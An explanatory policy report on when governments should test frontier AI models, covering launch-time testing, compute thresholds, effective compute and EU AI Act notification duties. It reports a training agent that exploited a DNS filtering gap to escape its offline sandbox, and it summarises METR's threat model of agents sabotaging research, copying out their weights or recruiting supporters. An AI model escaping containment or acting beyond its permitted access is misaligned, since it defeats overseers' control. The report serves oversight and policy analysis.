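# Training checkpoints and capability milestones as triggers for government testing of AI models

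## Why testing at launch misses some models

The US and UK governments test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers mostly give the testers access in the period before a model's public launch, so the planned launch is the trigger, the event that obliges or invites a developer to notify a government or open a model to testing. A government could instead ask for a test when a training run passes a certain size, when a partly trained model reaches a certain score, when a developer finds a certain ability in a model, when staff first use the model in their work, or on fixed dates. The choice of trigger matters most for models that spend a long time inside a company before launch and for models that never launch.

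### How developers build a large model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the program that runs them. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of words takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

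Chips fail during runs of that length, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. They can restart from a checkpoint after a fault, or run it to see how well the half-trained model is doing. A checkpoint is a rough but working model, so anyone who steals the file has the model.

After pretraining, a model continues a text fluently but follows instructions badly. Developers fix this in post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Much of a current model's skill at long jobs, such as writing software or searching the web, comes from this stage, as does its tendency to refuse harmful requests. During reinforcement learning the model often acts through tools inside a sandbox, a closed computing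 environment meant to keep its actions from affecting real systems.

The developer's own staff and systems then use the model internally, and at release outsiders get access through a product, a paid API or a download. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour during internal use, and guards against misuse at scale after release.

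In practice the stages overlap. Staff may start using a model while post-training continues, one pretrained model can become several products, and some models are research versions that nobody plans to sell. Outsiders can also get early access. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers worked for several months with snapshots from different stages of training, according to the company's account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, for a model it already planned to release.

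### How the US and UK test models now

In the United States, a small division of the Commerce Department does this testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it signed its 2026 agreements as CAISI.

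Those agreements date from May 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had been partners since 2024, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that both partnerships continued under updated memoranda. All five companies take part voluntarily.

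The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release, focusing on abilities relevant to national security. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can participate, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST noted that some covered state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased.

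So CAISI does see some unreleased models, but NIST did not say whether these were awaiting launch or were for internal use only. The agreements, as publicly described, do not specify any event during training or internal use at which a company must submit a model. Newer US policy also ties the timing of government access to release. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which participating developers make certain models available to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners first receive them. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

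CAISI is also short of people and money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports.

That counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, was set up after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. It tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and for the risk of misuse. Most of those models come from American companies, and the institute's access to them was briefly in doubt in the autumn of 2026. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The stated purpose, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks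 OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

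On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with the British before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Still, for about two weeks an informal request from a third party hindered the better-funded of the two institutes from getting the models it exists to test. Under a voluntary arrangement, a testing body has few grounds to insist on access when that happens.

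### The argument that risk begins before launch

On 17 January 2025 METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short essay against relying on tests at launch. The essay contrasts AI models with products that governments already test before sale, such as cars, children's toys and medical devices. Most of the danger from these products falls on the customer, so a test before sale comes early enough. But a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still on the developer's own computers.

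METR describes three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model, and use them to cause harm. Employees could secretly misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. And an AI agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, could pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or recruit human supporters. METR adds that an agent could do this during training, before anyone has decided to use it.

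METR says that AI able to do AI research, like AI able to help with advanced bioweapons, calls for strict security long before release. A model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer can shorten the time to the next model. If the developer uses that next model in the same way, it could build several generations internally before a government tester receives one.

These risks begin at different times, so a trigger that comes early enough for one may be too late for another. Theft becomes a danger with the first checkpoint worth stealing. METR observes that training is harder to undo than use, because a company can withdraw a product or stop its staff from using a model, but someone can steal the weights as long as the company holds them. Misuse by insiders becomes possible once staff have access. Loss of control becomes possible once the model can act through tools, which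 may happen during reinforcement learning. A model can speed up AI research as soon as the company uses it internally.

Testing alone does not remove any of these dangers. Knowing that a checkpoint is good at hacking helps prevent its theft only if the developer then tightens security, which takes time. This is presumably why METR asks developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, as well as to test earlier, and at a minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants developers to disclose how they decide to train larger models, and wants stronger protection for whistleblowers.

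Secrecy also creates risks. METR gives the example of an image generator that has no safeguards and can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People who don't know such a system exists are easier to fool, because they have less reason to be suspicious of pictures. METR concedes that secrecy also gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of, and it does not ask developers to publish everything.

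In January 2025, this argument was based largely on what models might soon be able to do. METR cited no incident in which an unreleased model had caused harm.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety policy. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

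OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses risks that arise before a model is launched. It requires safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" level. For models at the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

A second pause followed a month later, and more is known about its cause. On 20 September an AI agent was practising search tasks in a training run. It was supposed to have access only to an offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live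 internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's report as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI later said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and that frontier training would now run without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

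The incident happened while the model was still in training, so a test timed to its launch would have come too late. An earlier test of the model might not have helped either. The fault was in a network filter, and evaluators measuring the agent's abilities on a separate machine would not have found it. The case is better evidence for telling a government early, and for letting outsiders inspect the containment around a training run, than for running the usual capability tests sooner. Much also depended on the company, which decided to stop and wrote the account that outsiders have.

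The other evidence from 2026 is about the gap between the models companies use and those they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI both held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

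Mills's sources are anonymous and she gives no measure of the gap, so readers can't tell from her report whether it is three months of progress or twelve. There is little doubt that the gap exists, though. Mills points to the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to settle in over 150 years. A mathematician at Anthropic produced the proof with a research version of Claude that the company had not released.

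OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Such a delay would keep a finished model inside the company for longer before testing at launch began. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

If companies begin to hold back the models that worry them most, government testing at launch will cover only the models they consider safe enough to sell. A company can also plan from the start to launch nothing for years, as the founders of Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024.

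### What testing at launch does well

Testing at launch is still useful because evaluators have the finished model, so their results apply to what people will use. A mid-training checkpoint may lack abilities that post-training will add. It also has few of the released version's safeguards, so evaluators cannot yet test whether they work.

Models also reach the most people after launch. Despite its criticism of pre-release testing, METR agrees that it can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. METR considers such testing probably necessary but not sufficient, and does not want developers to abandon it.

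Developers train many experimental models and abandon most of them. Sending each one to a government laboratory would also delay ordinary research and overwhelm the testers. A body with $10 million a year has to choose which models to test, and a planned launch at least identifies those that a developer takes seriously.

A launch also gives a government leverage. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Officials could make the request because OpenAI wanted to sell the model. A launch is also public, unlike events inside a training run, so anyone can ask afterwards whether the government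 tested the model.

### The five parts of a trigger

Any alternative to the launch has to settle the same five matters, and the launch itself shows what they are.

| Part | What it settles | The launch as a trigger in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The fact or number that counts | The developer's plan to release a model |
| Point at which it fires | The value or moment that sets off the duty | Some time before a launch date that the developer picks |
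| Who knows first | The person or body that can see that the point has come | The developer |
| Duty that follows | What the developer must do, or has agreed to do: notify, share documents, open the model to testers | Access for CAISI, by voluntary agreement |
| Deadline | How long the developer has, and whether work may go on meanwhile | For certain models, a window of up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them |

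A trigger can be strong in one part and weak in another. A count of training operations is more exact than a judgement that a model could "substantially help" a weapon-builder, but it is a weaker indicator of danger. A government that must be notified of a model may still have no right to test it. A long deadline can allow months of internal use before outside testing begins. The developer nearly always knows first that a trigger has been met, so a government needs either an honest report or its own way to check.

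## Counting training compute and finding the moment a threshold is crossed

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal or voluntary duties apply. The European Union uses 10^25 FLOP, and recent state laws in California and New York use 10^26. Engineers need a running total to know when a training run has crossed a threshold, and they can calculate it from the model or from the hardware.

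### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For every token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. During training the program also works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, and this takes about 4 more. The total is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

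Parameters here are the same as weights. The word "active" matters because many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 200 billion of them on any one token, only the 200 billion enter the formula.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters takes 6 × 200 billion, or 1.2 × 10^12, operations per token. The run reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 83 trillion. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can predict from the plan whether the run will cross a threshold, and roughly when.

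The formula is an approximation. It leaves out the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, which requires a lot of computation when the texts are long. It also leaves out recalculation. Engineers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which can raise the real figure from 6 operations to about 8.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and counts what the chips did:

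training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A hypothetical lab has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 per day. The lab spends 60 days on pretraining and 30 on reinforcement learning.

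| Time since the start | Running total | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 days | 10^25 FLOP | The run crosses the EU threshold |
| 60 days | 4.1 × 10^25 | Pretraining ends |
| 90 days | 6.2 × 10^25 | Reinforcement learning ends |
| 145 days | 10^26 | The run would cross the Californian and New York threshold if it continued |

This lab crosses the lower threshold in its third week and never reaches the higher one. The exact day depends heavily on utilisation. At 50% the lab would reach 10^25 after 11.6 days, and at 30% after 19.3. The number format also affects the calculation. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, usually about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so an engineer who uses the 16-bit peak speed for a model trained in 8-bit will report about half the true count.

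Each method can serve as a check on the other. Sixty days of pretraining on this cluster should be enough to train the 200-billion-parameter model on about 35 trillion tokens. If the lab's data records show only 20 trillion, then about 1.7 × 10^25 operations were used for something else, perhaps recalculation, a failed run or a second model. An outside inspector could make this comparison only with access to both sets of records.

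### What should count towards the total

There was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article published by the institute LawAI. They note that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. This is the narrowest way to count, while the EU's method is much broader and includes most work intended to make the model more capable before release.

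Leaving out an abandoned run seems most reasonable when engineers delete the failed model, because its training then contributes nothing to the next model's weights, although they may have learned something from it. But developers also reuse old checkpoints. They may go back ten days to a point before something went wrong, or continue pretraining last year's model on new data. In the second case, the count has to start from last year's total, or a developer could reset it to zero by renaming the model. Counting only the "final" run is a particular problem if a lab never releases a model, because no launch marks any of its runs as final and the lab could describe each one as an experiment.

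Synthetic data is text that another model wrote. Writing it takes only 2 operations per parameter for each token, since no weights change. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training text, it uses 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. If it writes ten drafts of everything and the lab keeps only the best, it uses 10^25. The new model then reaches the threshold before its own training begins if the count includes the nine rejected drafts, which the lab may have produced months earlier on a different cluster.

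Distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a large "teacher", raises a similar question. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the EU threshold, even if training its teacher took 10^26. Adding the teacher's whole total to every student would put many small, weak models over the threshold, while ignoring it would leave some strong ones under. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, points out that New York's law covers models distilled from a model above its threshold, while California's does not mention distillation.

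Pistillo and colleagues described post-training as far less compute-intensive than pretraining, so leaving it out made little difference. Leaving it out would make a large difference in the example lab, where reinforcement learning accounts for a third of the total. Reinforcement learning compute is also hard to calculate from the model, because writing the attempts, grading them with other models and learning from some of them each take a different amount of compute per token. Calculating it from the chips used is simpler, but utilisation is often lower while a model is writing. If utilisation fell to 20% during the 30 days of reinforcement learning, the example lab's total would be 5.2 × 10^25 operations instead of 6.2 × 10^25. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if its fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

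Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights or by joining separately trained parts. Five runs of 4 × 10^24 each stay under 10^25, but together they make 2 × 10^25. If all five started from the same pretrained model, that sum is too high because it counts the shared pretraining five times.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises Pistillo and Villalobos's list of ways to build a strong model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a small trained model into a larger one, or use more compute when the model is run. Counting all the training compute a model inherits from its predecessors closes off most of the first three, but does nothing about the fourth.

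### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that governments should use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Pistillo and colleagues likewise argue that crossing the threshold should start further scrutiny, and that the law should include a way to update the threshold.

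They argue partly on practical grounds that a leading model cannot be trained without a great deal of compute, which a developer can estimate before the run and measure afterwards. A government can therefore learn about a large model months before there is anything to test. A test for skill at biology or hacking, by contrast, requires a working model, expert staff and a judgement about the result. Most people would also fall below the threshold. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the example lab's 90-day run would cost about $86 million, far more than most universities and small companies can afford.

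The scientific case rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute, data and model size grow together. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. Pistillo and colleagues cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic. Performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

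Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from the way evaluators score the tests. If an answer earns a point only when every digit is right, a steadily improving model will appear to learn arithmetic suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. Attack software that almost works, for example, does no damage. For a trigger, it makes little difference who is right about the cause. If a model may have abilities that its developer did not expect, a government cannot wait for the developer to report them before it asks for a test. Training compute gives the government a reason to test even when no one has found such abilities.

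The filter still misses small but dangerous models. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known biochemical agents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, tried to cover such cases with a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one.

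### Efficiency gains and effective compute

A more general difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations by improving the data, network design and training procedure. Ho and colleagues put many AI benchmarks on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Pistillo and colleagues had relied on earlier research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

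At the sixfold annual rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only 10^25 in about 15 months, compared with two and a half years at the older rate. A legislature can easily take 15 months to pass a law, so the models it meant to cover may fall below the threshold by the time the duties begin.

Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this. It is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts should give equally capable models. The calculation is simple:

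effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a chosen reference date

If the example lab's methods are six times as efficient as those of a year earlier, its 6.2 × 10^25 operations are equivalent to about 3.7 × 10^26 operations with the older methods. The model would cross a threshold of 10^26 effective FLOP but not one of 10^26 ordinary FLOP.

The hard part is measuring the efficiency gain. A developer can train one series of small models with the old methods and another with the new ones, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same prediction error. But the result may not hold for large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little at small scale and much more at large scale. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times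 as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A developer that measured this gain only on small models would greatly underestimate the effective compute of a large one.

Effective compute also depends on how performance is measured. Prediction error after pretraining leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, so two models with equal effective compute on that measure can differ widely in their ability to write software. Effective compute is still a better guide to ability than a plain count of operations, but it loses much of what makes compute attractive to a regulator. Anyone with the chip records can check a plain count, whereas the efficiency figure rests on experiments that only the developer has, and the developer has a reason to prefer a low figure.

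### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which mainly discusses another possible measure, prediction error. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he attributed the low figures to fast algorithmic progress and argued that training compute was no longer a sufficient guide to a model's capabilities.

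The total appears to include reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that it does. The post also quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. So the result does not come from leaving reinforcement learning out of the count.

In a note that Willison (2025) published on his blog in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, most of the company's new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

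This is strong evidence against 10^26 as a trigger, because a law that defined frontier models by that number alone would have missed most of the year's releases from one of the leading developers. The evidence against 10^25, the EU threshold, is weaker. Kaplan gave no figures for individual models, and "considerably less" than 10^26 could still be several times 10^25.

The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. In his hypothetical calculation, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to reproduce it, and more to match its successors. On those numbers, the threshold would still cover the most dangerous models for now,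 but another year of sixfold efficiency gains would reduce the compute needed to reproduce Fable 5.0 to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

backslashN was worried about international agreements. Several proposals would let developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If a cluster of modest size is enough, there are many more places to watch. For a national trigger the problem is similar, since a secretive lab could reach the frontier without ever building something that stands out by its size.

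Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, and he lowered that estimate after the disclosure. A government relying on outside estimates could have made the same mistake and expected reports that the developer had no duty to send.

### Compute spent after training

A count of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses on a task after training, which also affects its performance. With more of it, a model can reason at greater length, try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work as an agent for days. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can sample many answers and reason for longer. None of the threshold rules he reviewed imposes any duty for compute used this way.

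Evaluators normally cap the compute that an agent may spend during a test. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the cap changed the measured ability of frontier models, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to be advancing. Results that AISI published in March 2026 had already suggested that modest caps understated what models could do in cybersecurity.

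This extra effort takes little compute compared with training. The example model, with 200 billion active parameters, needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to write one token. An agent that writes 10 million tokens on a single problem therefore uses about 4 × 10^18 operations, which the example lab's whole cluster can perform in half a second. The lab could give thousands of problems that much effort without adding anything to the model's training count.

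A lab that never releases its model can do even more of this, because it has no customers to serve. After its 90 days of training, all 20,000 chips can run the model on the lab's own research. At their training speed, which is optimistic for text generation, they could generate about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. The training compute count would stay at 6.2 × 10^25 operations however long the chips ran.

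Despite this objection, a training threshold can still be useful as a filter, because extra compute during use builds on the capabilities a model gained in training. But testers should report how much compute the model used in any test the threshold triggers, and a single test at the end of training may soon be out of date.

### Lower, adjustable and combined thresholds

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already leaves a wider margin than those of the American states. But a lower threshold covers more models, most of which will be harmless. Pistillo and colleagues counted only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 but more than 200 by the time they wrote. A testing body as small as the American one could not examine them all.

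Lawmakers can also allow the compute threshold to change over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting very large training runs and suggests that an expert panel should regularly revise its threshold. The panel would use broad capability tests to decide how far to move it. When a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the panel would lower the threshold.

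Suppose a panel set the threshold at 10^26 and divided it by six every year. The threshold would be 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. At $2 per chip-hour on the example lab's chips, the cost of reaching it would drop from about $139 million to about $4 million over those two years. The rule would still track the same level of ability, but it would now apply to many university groups and start-ups.

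A panel would therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. If the aim is to find every model above a fixed level of danger, the number has to fall as methods improve. If the aim is to look at the few most advanced models, the number should follow the leading developers' spending. For years that would have meant raising it, since the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The second aim is cheaper, and one can defend it by arguing that society has had time to prepare for older abilities. That argument is weak when the ability is help with a biological weapon, which remains dangerous after it has become common.

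Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object to any threshold of this kind because developers will respond to it. Some may stop training just below the line and release a model that is less reliable than further training would have made it. Others may favour designs that use fewer operations for reasons unrelated to safety. Several lower tiers with lighter duties would weaken the incentive, since crossing any one of them would add less of a burden. A first tier might require only a notice that training is under way, and a higher one might require a safety plan or a test.

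A law can also use other criteria to correct the count, but their effect depends on how the law joins them. Apart from its rule on distillation, New York requires both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, so the cost test can only narrow the law's reach and cannot extend it to cheap, capable models. Joining criteria with "or" widens the reach. For example, a government could require notice when a model crosses the compute threshold or does well on a capability test. The EU leaves room for this by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25 operations.

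A government could also count a lab's computing capacity instead of its training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals to set a threshold for a whole cluster at 10^20 FLOP per second. The example lab's chips have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19, so it would stay below that threshold until it had 100,000 of them. A capacity threshold takes effect when a lab assembles its hardware, before any training begins, and it avoids the disputes over abandoned runs and synthetic data. But a cluster of that size may be used to serve customers or forecast the weather, so a government would still have to ask what the chips were being used for.

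## The European Union's duty to notify at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a compute threshold and a deadline for notification. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office, but has been able to fine developers for breaking them only since 2 August 2026.

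### From a compute count to a legal class

The Act places its strictest duties on developers of models "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes it has once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The European Commission expects this level to change as models improve (*Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The legal threshold of 10^25 operations stays the same until it is amended, so over time more of the models above it will be ordinary ones.

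Under *Article 52*, a developer can therefore argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the class, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the example lab, at more than six times the threshold, would start from a weak position. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards a risk that needs safeguards as still present. The developer has to meet all its duties while it waits for an answer.

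This procedure suits a model that turned out mediocre despite the large amount of compute used to train it. But a new model that contains as much information about pathogens as last year's best models might also escape the presumption, simply because this year's best models contain more.

The Commission can also designate a model, even one below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation could cover capable models trained with too little compute to reach the threshold, but only if the Commission knows they exist. The number of users also doesn't help in assessing an unreleased model.

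### What goes into the total

Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data the developer discarded. Anyone who merges models has to add up the compute used to produce all the weights. Developers can leave out compute used for evaluations, reward models, recalculation to save memory, experiments that only added to the staff's knowledge, and training a teacher model for distillation.

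The exemption for teacher models may leave a gap. A lab could keep a strong model with 200 billion active parameters in-house, have it write 10 trillion tokens of text, and train a student with 20 billion active parameters on that text. Writing the text takes 4 × 10^24 operations and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24. The student's total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the threshold, however much compute went into training the teacher.

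The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as a single model. This may include a student model distilled from a teacher, since the Commission mentions distillation when explaining why it takes such a broad view, but it does not say explicitly whether a student belongs to its teacher's run.

The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A lab whose honest estimate is 8 × 10^24 operations might actually have used 1.04 × 10^25 and would have no reason to notify the Commission.

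### Why the duty can arise before training

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore arise before the model exists.

Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before a run ends whether it will cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines therefore advise developers to estimate the total before they start the large pretraining run. The two weeks for notifying the Commission begin if the estimate is above 10^25; otherwise, the developer should keep track of its actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise tells developers to notify "when developing" such a model.

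That leaves open exactly when a developer "knows". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides a model's development into six "knowledge points".

| Knowledge point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate size, the most compute it could use |
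| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough size, amount of data |
| Scaling experiments (small trial runs) | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and reliable estimates |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips set aside for the run |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The exact total |

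The study recommends notification at the resource commitment, when the developer can confidently estimate the compute but has not yet spent most of it. It gives only rough timings for this point, either one to three or three to four weeks before training.

A developer can also tell earlier that it will cross the threshold if it plans to exceed it by a wide margin. The example lab intends to use 6.2 × 10^25 operations. Even if its design-stage estimate were three times too high, the run would still use about 2 × 10^25. The lab could reasonably notify the Commission one to three months ahead, whereas a lab aiming for 1.1 × 10^25 might not be sure until it had finished its trial runs. The Commission's wording tends to favour early notice, since the test is whether a developer can reasonably foresee that a crossing is "reasonably likely".

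Some runs have no clear starting point. A developer may keep updating one model for years, or cross the threshold during post-training. If the example lab used its whole cluster for reinforcement learning on one of its own finished models, which had already used 8 × 10^24 operations, it would reach 10^25 in about three days. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer notify when it commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

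The Commission normally treats a developer that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the new provider must send its own notification. A lab could do a good deal of extra training on another company's open-weight model without reaching that threshold.

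### The example lab's deadlines

If the lab commits its chips ten days before training and treats that as the point when it knows the run will pass 10^25 operations, it has to notify by day 4 of the run. By then it has used about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 5% of the planned total.

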